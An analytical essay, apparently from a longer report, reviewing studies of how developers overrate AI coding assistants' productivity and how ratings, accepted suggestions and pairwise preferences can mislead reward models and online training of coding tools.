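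Other studies have found people misjudging their performance after using AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, over three surveys, the gap between belief and performance on complex problems grew as AI use increased, but this doesn't show that AI use was the cause. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practiced with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it and didn't recognize the decline.

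### Expecting AI to help

The cleanest experiments test expectation, because researchers can do this without using any AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI system would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, though no such system existed. Participants who believed in it expected to do better and afterward still thought they had, but their error rates did not differ significantly.

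In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen, with a sham AI supposedly switched on for half of the trials. Before and after the task, they rated their speed with the AI from 0 (slower) to 100 (faster), where 50 meant no difference. The average rating fell from 62.5 to 54.6. Their reactions took 604 milliseconds with the sham AI and 611 without it, a difference of about 1%, so the slight feeling of speed that remained was partly accurate.

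Warnings did little to lower expectations. Kloft and colleagues told about half the participants that the system had made earlier users perform worse, but these participants still expected it to help. In an online follow-up with 90 people, even those who had to pass a comprehension test on the warning rated their expected speed at 60.7.

These studies show that believing they have AI support can be enough to make people feel helped. They don't show that expectation explains a 39-point gap, because the effects after use were small and only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the sham system. But people expect much more from real AI than from help in general. People surveyed by Yu and colleagues predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds, while others predicted that help from a highly intelligent person would save them only about 11.

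Using AI may not correct the expectation that it is faster. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some of 592 participants complete two tasks with AI and the others complete them alone. On the easy tasks that followed, those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although participants who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. The timer was hidden, so participants couldn't see how long they took.

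### Which causes could favor one AI response over another

A cause matters most for preference training if it makes one response look better than another response to the same request. The possibilities below are inferences from how each cause would work, and none of these studies tested them on pairs of responses.

| Possible cause | Could it affect a choice between two responses? |
|---|---|
| Less effort feels like less time | Yes. One response may supply a complete patch while another asks the developer a question first. |
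| Progress comes early, costs later | Yes. A large patch may look nearly finished but need more cleanup than a small one. |
| Waiting goes uncounted | Sometimes. A slow response could get too much credit in live use, but someone comparing two finished responses doesn't wait for either. |
| Polish passes for quality | Yes. The same code can come with a hesitant explanation or a confident one. |
| People expect AI to help | Mostly no. The expectation applies to both responses, unless the user can see that a more famous model wrote one of them. |

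Expectation has the best experimental support, but it is the least likely to distort a comparison between two responses. It can help explain why developers overrate AI as a whole without giving a model anything to exploit. The evidence is weaker for causes that could make one response feel more productive than another, so the placebo studies alone don't make a strong case for a harmful training effect.

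### Ease is a benefit too

A developer could have good reasons to rate an assistant highly even if it saved no time, such as less strain or tedium. Someone might knowingly accept spending ten minutes longer on a task because it leaves them with more energy for the next one. In the METR trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged productivity alone could explain this.

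Developers seem to value other things besides speed. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was 0.34, so the two shared only about 12% of their variation. In interviews, developers also mentioned frustration, mental load and the ability to solve problems without asking colleagues.

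Public reviews of AI coding assistants mix productivity with other qualities. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *My productivity is boosted, but ...*, examined 361 reviews and found comments on accuracy, ease of use, response time, memory of earlier context and price alongside productivity. A reviewer may give an assistant five stars because it is free, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer misjudged how much time it saved.

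Users are the best authority on whether they liked an AI's help, but they can be sincere and still wrong about whether it saved them time. A high rating is not by itself evidence of an error, since the user may only mean that they liked the help. The error is treating "I liked this" as if it meant "this saved me time", which a company does if it uses thumbs-up clicks to measure productivity.

The two statements can still influence each other. A developer may like an assistant partly because it seems fast, and might like it less after learning that it wasn't. Yu and colleagues found that both people who used AI and people who worked alone commonly said they chose their method because it was faster. At least on those small tasks, many of the AI users thought AI was both faster and easier, so they weren't knowingly giving up time for ease.

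### How to word the question

Chen and colleagues asked developers about satisfaction and time separately, and found that the answers differed. But their question about how much time Copilot saved per week offered five answers, from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week", so developers who lost time couldn't report it. If Copilot saved half of the developers an hour and slowed the other half down by an hour, accurate respondents would report an average saving of 30 minutes when the true average was zero.

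A fairer question lets people report lost time as easily as saved time, as the slower-to-faster scale used by Kloft and colleagues does. It also helps to ask separately about the time taken with AI and the time the task would have taken without it. Asking "How long did this take, including prompting, waiting and fixing the result?" reminds people of the parts they might forget, and developers can check the answer against logs. The answer to "How long would it have taken without AI?" is still a guess, but asking for it separately shows how much of the claimed saving depends on it.

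When raters are asked which of two AI responses they prefer, they can weigh ease, tone, expected quality and speed however they like. A narrower question is which response would get them to finished, working code sooner. By asking both, the company could see where the answers differ and decide how much weight to give ease, instead of leaving an unknown mixture in the reward model's scores. But the narrower question still requires a prediction, and a confident explanation could mislead even a careful rater.

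## From faster coding to delivered software

A company might want an AI assistant to help it produce finished code that works, complete tasks sooner, release more software or earn more money. "Realized productivity" can mean any of these, so anyone who trains a model on results has to choose which one to measure.

The measures run from the time a fixed task takes to the volume of code, the number of changes merged, the software released and finally the value to the organization. Any of them can improve while the next one doesn't. A developer who finishes a task in half the time may spend the time saved in meetings instead of writing more code. An assistant can write 300 lines where 100 would do, which adds code but no extra changes to merge. A team can merge twice as many changes and still release its app once a month. It can also release twice as many apps without adding value if nobody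 uses them.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The autocomplete users started in 2022, with a tool that suggests code as the developer types. The agent users started in 2025, with tools that edit whole files under the developer's supervision.

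| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Pass-through, the share of a coding gain that shows up in finished software, depends on how coding output is measured. For supervised agents, the percentage increase in releases is about 3% of the percentage increase in lines of code, 19% of the increase in commits and 31% of the increase in pull requests.

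The study's best-known result is that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 180% is the sum of 36% from autocomplete, 109% from supervised agents and 34% from agents that work on their own. These effects were measured in different groups of adopters, so no single group increased its commits by 180%. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two as much weight as a busy professional. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active.

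Some of the drop between commits and releases may come from how the researchers counted. They could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of those in the commit analysis for supervised agents. A release with ten new features also counts the same as one with a single fix. Wordy AI code can inflate line counts, but Demirer and colleagues point out that it can't explain why the gains keep shrinking after commits.

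They attribute the shrinking gains mainly to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing and coordinating. In their model, output at one stage grows by a factor G that depends on the growth at the stage before:

G = [0.75 · G(previous)⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 reflects how heavily each stage relies on the previous stage's output. The exponent −3 gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the autocomplete results. If lines of code grow by a factor of 3.28, the formula gives growth factors of 1.54 for files and, four stages later, 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even with an unlimited supply of code, releases would grow by only about 9%.

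That limit assumes that people spend no more time on the later stages than before and that AI doesn't help with them. Agents do help with them, and the formula underestimates agents' effect on files, commits and pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve.

Releasing more software doesn't guarantee that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that about 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025. But new apps received about as many ratings in total in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

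### Code review as the bottleneck

In most companies, a colleague reviews a change before it is merged. If a team can review 20 changes a day, writing 26 instead of 20 only makes the queue longer.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found such a bottleneck in data from 718 firms. It compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

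Completed tasks, which firms counted only once the code was in use, showed no statistically significant increase, and neither did completed projects. The estimates rule out a gain above 12%, so any gain was at most 40% as large as the increase in lines of code. Larger tasks could have hidden a gain, but Chen and Stratton found no change in how long a statistical model predicted each task would take an engineer.

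A company can clear the queue by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

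The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

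The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, but the number per developer grew to about 1.4 times its earlier level because developers made so many more changes. Some faults may also have gone unnoticed, and so not been reversed, because people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Bug fixes increased more than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

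The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues say their checks "do not show the value of the added code". They had no data on releases or on what customers got from the changes.

Human review may be becoming less common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The typical rate for those that did was about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it.

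### Why the studies disagree

Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 109%, while Chen and Stratton found that agents raised them by only 20%. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as having adopted AI even if many of its engineers rarely use it, and they give this as a likely reason for their lower estimates. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose to adopt a tool, and they give occasional programmers the same weight as frequent ones.

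The doubling that He and colleagues found also overstates what they can attribute to AI. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that AI raised the company's output between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold, depending on how much of the company-wide rise it caused. The company also offered nearly ideal conditions, with no limits on AI use and many new projects. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial also occurred in large, mature codebases.

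The results for finished software are harder to reconcile. Releases rose 20% among agent users on GitHub, while Chen and Stratton rule out a rise in completed tasks above 12%. Many GitHub users can release their own projects whenever they like, but engineers at firms usually need a colleague's approval. A release and a completed task are also different units. None of the three studies assigned AI at random, so differences between the people or firms that adopted it may explain some of the disagreement.

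None of them measures a gap between perception and outcome either, because they didn't compare developers' beliefs with results on the same measure. A developer who feels 30% faster at writing code may be right even if the firm delivers no more software, so it would be a mistake to treat that feeling as evidence about deliveries.

### Speed and value

Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard that nobody needs. It takes two hours instead of the 20 it would have taken by hand, which is a tenfold speedup. But the apparent saving of 18 hours isn't real, because the engineer wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI.

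If AI doesn't speed up anything else, the engineer now does 38 hours of useful work in a 40-hour week, 5% less than before. But the week's output would have taken 58 hours by hand, so someone who measures output in hours of work by hand would report a 45% gain. Epoch AI, a research organization, has estimated how long engineers would have needed to produce their AI-assisted code by hand. It similarly cautions that these estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

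Software that is quick to build can still be worth having. The dashboard only has to be worth two hours of the engineer's ordinary work to break even, which is a tenth of the value the 20 hours suggest. METR asked about value separately from speed in its May survey because the two can differ this much.

In *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), the software consultant James Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, so the cost of AI counts too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. That is still small next to an engineer's salary, but spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

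A useless dashboard distorts preference training only if raters give one response more undeserved credit for it than another. For example, one response might be ten pages of charts and another a question about whether a single number would be enough. A rater impressed by the amount of finished work would pick the first, even if the second would have saved everyone time.

### From more code to faster research

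Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more research that implies. The simplest version of the model is:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output grew, β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which each researcher's total output grew. The model assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If researchers spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

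The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If it can't, researchers will shift time from coding to the other work. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they must code far more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time. If extra code can make up for the shortage, they will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same eightfold increase. U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions, but falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

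Kwa's estimate is much more optimistic than the model of Demirer and colleagues, largely because Kwa assumes researchers can move the hours they save to whatever is holding them up, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed. A company's gain in delivered software therefore depends largely on whether developers use the time they save on coding to review their colleagues' changes.

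Kwa gives three reasons why the gain might still be below twofold, the first of which is verbosity. Kwa roughly estimates that developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research is between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because most of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code.

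Researchers may also be producing a lot of barely useful code. AI might make them more than 20 times as fast at writing code only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualize how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Finally, people may write more code because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's calculation assumes they divide their time to make the most research progress. If they instead choose work that feels productive, they could raise code output without raising research output, and the formula would count the extra code as progress.

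More recent evidence from Anthropic concerns its models, which are closer to what the company values than lines of code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company, including internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

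METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, the assessment is good evidence that AI now produces large gains in at least one setting, because wordier code wouldn't by itself make Anthropic's models better at these tasks.

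The assessment doesn't show how much faster each researcher works, because progress also depends on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a sustained doubling of the pace of research and development might require researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. But a rule of thumb that Kwa borrows from another researcher implies that a 3.5-fold gain would be enough. Depending on which assumptions are right, the staff may be judging AI's help fairly well or overestimating it more than threefold.

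### What each measure can tell a developer of AI models

The measures available soonest are also the least direct measures of value. The company training a model may see how much code the model writes for a customer but not whether the customer releases it. The times below are rough and vary between projects.

| Measure | How soon it is known | Who sees it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
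| Time on a fixed task | Minutes to days | The developer, and anyone with access to time logs | It leaves out later review and repairs, and a time saving requires a comparison with similar work done another way. |
| Volume of code | Immediately | The developer and often the AI company | Wordy or unnecessary code increases it. |
| Changes merged | Hours to weeks | The developer's team and managers | It rises if developers split up their work or reviewers check less carefully. |
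| Software released | Weeks to months | The organization and its users | Large and small releases count the same, and nobody may use the result. |
| Value to the organization | Months to years, if ever | Managers and customers, each in part | Many other things affect it, so it is hard to trace to a single AI response. |

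## What ratings, clicks and accepted suggestions record

A company training the next version of a coding assistant can collect users' reactions within seconds, but it can't wait months to find out how useful each piece of software turns out to be. How much the company can learn from those reactions depends on what users know when they react and on which users react.

### Ratings

The developer who clicked thumbs-up on the patch for reading dates didn't yet know whether a colleague would object to it in review or whether it would fail on an unusual date. Few people go back and change a rating after finding out.

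Most users never rate anything. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that asked users for one to five stars each time it stopped work. They collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Just under 1,000 people gave ratings, which covered about 5% of interactions and averaged 4.07 stars.

People who rated the agent had sent it more messages than people who didn't. Rated and unrated sessions differed little on the 14 other features the researchers compared, such as the user's mood and the agent's mistakes. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the people who gave no rating would have rated the agent. Someone who gives up after one bad stretch probably doesn't leave a rating.

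Ratings were only weakly related to what developers did with the code. Their correlation was 0.10 with committing changes and 0.12 with pushing them (uploading them to a shared repository), so neither action accounts for more than about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. Pushing code is also a poor measure of success, since a developer may push a faulty patch or get a useful answer without changing any code. The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found concrete problems, such as failed tests and missing dependencies, so at least some users had good reason to be unhappy.

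In a randomized comparison in the same study, users rated OpenHands about 8% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks. Users may have favored the weaker model, or they may have noticed a real problem with GPT-5 that the benchmarks missed because no people take part in them. The second explanation is plausible because users also pushed code 16% less often with GPT-5. The researchers didn't measure how long the users' tasks took, so the ratings and the benchmarks could each be wrong.

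A rating given before the work is finished is partly a forecast. For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022), 46 professional programmers rated short pieces of AI-written code that they didn't have to use. Their ratings of the code's usefulness had a 0.94 correlation with how little effort they expected to spend fixing it. They rated 42% of the pieces that failed automatic tests as at least somewhat useful, which makes sense if the code needs only a small repair. But they never made the repairs, so nobody knows whether their forecasts were right. They also saw a correct solution beside the AI's code, and developers normally don't have one.

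*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes Agent Arena, an evaluation platform that distinguishes user satisfaction from task success. It records users' explicit confirmation that a task is complete separately from their praise and complaints, and from the effort they spend steering the agent.

### Choosing between two responses

When people have to choose between two responses, they can't approve of everything. But they usually choose after reading both and before using either, so they have to predict which will be more useful.

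*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) collected 2,038 choices from 779 people who submitted their own data and questions. For each choice, two AI agents analyzed the same data, and the user picked one of the finished reports without knowing which model had written it. The most common reason for a choice was that the report was "more complete". Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, as were reports that took longer to produce, even after the researchers adjusted for which models had written them.

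Three AI judges compared 500 of the same pairs, and people chose the report with more figures 13% more often than the judges did on average. The judges put more weight on whether the agent had validated its analysis and whether its numbers were consistent. Checking numbers takes longer than noticing charts, so users may have given too much credit for work they could see at a glance. But the extra figures may have been what users needed, the judges may have their own biases, and the researchers didn't check which reports proved more useful.

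*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured people's performance as well as their preferences. The researchers gave 126 people math and trivia questions, each with two AI-written plans for finding the answer. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then received one of the two at random. Over 4,388 attempts, the researchers recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long participants took. They used a statistical model to adjust for differences in skill, then compared the two plans for each question.

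The plan people preferred was the more helpful one less than 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants did about equally well with plans they had personally preferred and plans they had rejected, so differences in taste don't explain the mismatch. People favored plans that were short or repeated words from the question, but neither feature reliably made a plan more helpful. Reward models also scored the preferred plans above the helpful ones.

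This is direct evidence for the second claim in the chain, that one response can earn more undeserved credit than another to the same request. However, the evidence comes from math and trivia, and many pairs of plans may have been almost equally helpful because the researchers had checked the plans for quality. Participants tried each plan only about seven times on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%.

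The consistent preference for short plans matters more for training than any random errors. Whether people prefer shorter or fuller output seems to depend on the task, since they favored short plans in this study and fuller reports in DSArena.

### Accepting and copying code

An autocomplete assistant shows a suggestion in gray, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Every suggestion is accepted or rejected, so a company doesn't have to rely on the few people who give ratings. But when programmers decide, they may have looked at the code for only a second or two, and they haven't run it. Some programmers accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it.

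In an early study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), GitHub's researchers tested whether accepted suggestions could measure productivity. They emailed 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot." The researchers then looked for the usage measure that best predicted the average answer.

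The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that a programmer accepted, was the best predictor of how productive programmers said they felt in the survey. It did better than measures of whether the accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later. However, its correlation with the survey score was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the differences in that score.

A later version of the study, *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, argues that a suggestion can be valuable as a template even if the programmer rewrites it. That may be right, but acceptance would also predict the survey answers better than survival does if both acceptance and the answers reflected a good first impression. The study didn't measure how long tasks took or how well the code worked, so it can't distinguish these explanations and supports acceptance only as a measure of felt productivity.

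The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the assistant and when. Among US users it was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, although GitHub didn't change the model in that period. Less experienced programmers accepted more suggestions, so a company that counts acceptances gives their judgments extra weight.

Users of coding agents can accept changes to several files with one click. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 27 computer science students built a small web game with an agent that edited their code. About half of their review actions were clicks on "Accept All", while 14% were decisions to accept a single file. In another 5%, students accepted the changes by sending their next request. Some students saw no need to read the code because they could watch the game run, so their acceptance meant at most that the game seemed to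 work.

Accepted code can also disappear before the developer saves a version of the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions and found that only 59% of the agent-written code survived into users' commits.

Copying code from a chat takes more deliberate effort than pressing Tab, because the user has to select the code and find a place for it. But the user still copies the code before testing it in their own program. Counting copies also misses people who read an explanation and write the code themselves, and it is of little use for agents that edit files directly.

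### Acceptance compared with speed

Researchers have to measure performance as well to find out whether these signals favor the models that help most. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both for 243 participants, who had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI, and everyone else used one of seven models. Three suggested code as participants typed, and four answered questions in a chat window.

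The researchers wrote 17 tasks, including algorithm puzzles, data manipulation and changes to existing code, and gave each participant one of five sets. A task counted as complete only if the code passed hidden tests. The models received the task description only if participants typed it in, much as an assistant at work doesn't automatically have a description of what a developer wants.

Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows the results for the three models that the researchers tested as both autocomplete and chat. The times and helpfulness ratings combine the two forms.

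| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Models with better scores on coding benchmarks generally made people faster, though not in proportion. In chat, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on the HumanEval benchmark, but participants who used it were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with the control group (p = 0.04), and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

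People worked faster with the larger of the two CodeLlama models, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions, copied from fewer of its replies and rated it less helpful. A company choosing between them by acceptance rate would have picked the one people worked more slowly with. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that acceptance and copying track how helpful programmers think a model is, but not necessarily how well they perform with it.

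The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 came first on speed and on every signal, so the signals ranked two of the three possible pairs correctly. The case for misranking rests on the two CodeLlama models, where users appeared to prefer the smaller one but worked faster with the larger. The difference in acceptance between them could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.19), and the difference in copying wasn't significant either. The speed difference is better established, at least in chat, where people using the larger model were 23% faster (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%).

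GPT-4o was available only in chat, and the researchers added its group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Participants rated it 6.9 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in chat, but they weren't significantly faster with GPT-4o. The researchers tested too few models to distinguish a moderate correlation between preference and performance from no correlation.

Participants' comments suggest why they liked the larger CodeLlama less. More than half of those who used it for autocomplete complained that it lacked context, compared with about a third of those who used the smaller version. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, and people complained about the wait even though it didn't measurably affect their performance. People may overrate AI partly because they don't count the time they spend waiting for it, but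 these users noticed the wait and may have given it too much weight. If so, a company could improve its model's ratings by speeding up replies, even if users didn't finish their tasks any sooner.

The experiment is also a poor guide to current tools. About 80% of participants were students, the tasks took minutes, and the models are several generations old. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that none of the models could fully solve. Today's agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so users have less to misjudge, but they may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot before they accept the code.

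*(Im)Paired Programming* compared preference with performance more recently, though its agent ran on GPT-4.1. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave one group of students the agent and the other 27 students a chatbot that provided only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, so their preference for the agent matched their performance on that task.

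Afterward, the researchers asked all 54 students questions about their own code, then had them add features without the agent. The agent group scored much lower on the questions. They did only slightly better at adding features, although they started with better code, and they did worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally accurate.

The students knew they understood less of their code when they used the agent, and they still preferred it. They may have been reasonably trading understanding for speed, particularly if they expected to have an agent next time. But the researchers hadn't told them they would have to extend the code. A rating given after the first task would have reflected the time saved on the game but not the difficulty of changing it later.

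### Coming back to the product

Someone who returns to an assistant after a week has had time to find out whether its code worked, so the decision to return is better informed than a click on a new patch. But a company can't trace that decision to one response. People may return out of habit, because their employer pays for the tool, or because they enjoy using it. Most of the developers in METR's early-2025 trial kept using Cursor after it had apparently slowed them down. When people stop using an assistant, the company may not know whether the code was bad or the project ended.

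An early study of Copilot also found that most people preferred it even though it did not clearly make them faster. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) asked 24 people to complete one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an ordinary tool that completes one word or symbol at a time. Nineteen preferred Copilot. Tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five people failed their task with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which could also be chance.

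In three of the five Copilot failures, participants accepted incorrect code and then got stuck debugging it. They would have looked like satisfied users when they accepted the code. However, the study is too small to rule out a useful time saving, and participants had other reasons to like Copilot, which gave them a starting point and saved them from searching the web.

### Training on accepted suggestions

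Cursor, the company behind the editor of the same name, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, directly on what users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model receives 0.75 when a user accepts its suggestion, −0.25 when a user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

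0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 if users would accept it 40% of the time and −0.15 if they would accept it 10% of the time, so the model does better by showing the first and withholding the second. The break-even acceptance rate is 25%. A company could set a different break-even rate, t, by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

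The training algorithm needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how users will respond to the new one. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company can release a version, collect enough data and start the next round of training within about two hours.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. That is probably an improvement, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people. Cursor didn't report whether developers finished their work sooner.

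The simplified reward also ignores how much a suggestion helps. Suppose users would accept one suggestion 60% of the time, saving two seconds each time, and another 30% of the time, saving a minute. The first has the higher expected reward (0.35 versus 0.05), but the second has the higher expected saving (18 seconds versus 1.2), ignoring the time spent reading and rejecting suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't give the full formula or mention any adjustment for code that users later delete.

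This kind of training also differs from preference training because there is normally no second response to compare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to reinforcement learning software, points out that each request normally produces one response and one verdict. The model's alternative is to show nothing, so an error that cancels out when people choose between two responses can still affect training.

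Suppose developers accept every suggestion ten percentage points more often than they would if they knew how the code would turn out. A suggestion they would accept 20% of the time with that knowledge is accepted 30% of the time, and its expected reward rises from −0.05 to 0.05. Tab learns to show it when showing nothing would have been better. A general overestimate like this, which productivity studies test for, would make the model interrupt people too often. Cursor could compensate by raising the break-even point, but only if it knew the size of the overestimate.

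### What companies disclose

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on how people respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Users usually respond to an edit within an hour, which is long enough to notice a crash but often too short for a colleague to review the edit. In one comparison, a new version's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

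Cursor doesn't disclose how long an edit must remain to count or how it identifies a dissatisfied reply. It also doesn't say whether these two measures are part of the reward or only a check on the finished model. Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, but Cursor hasn't published the formula.

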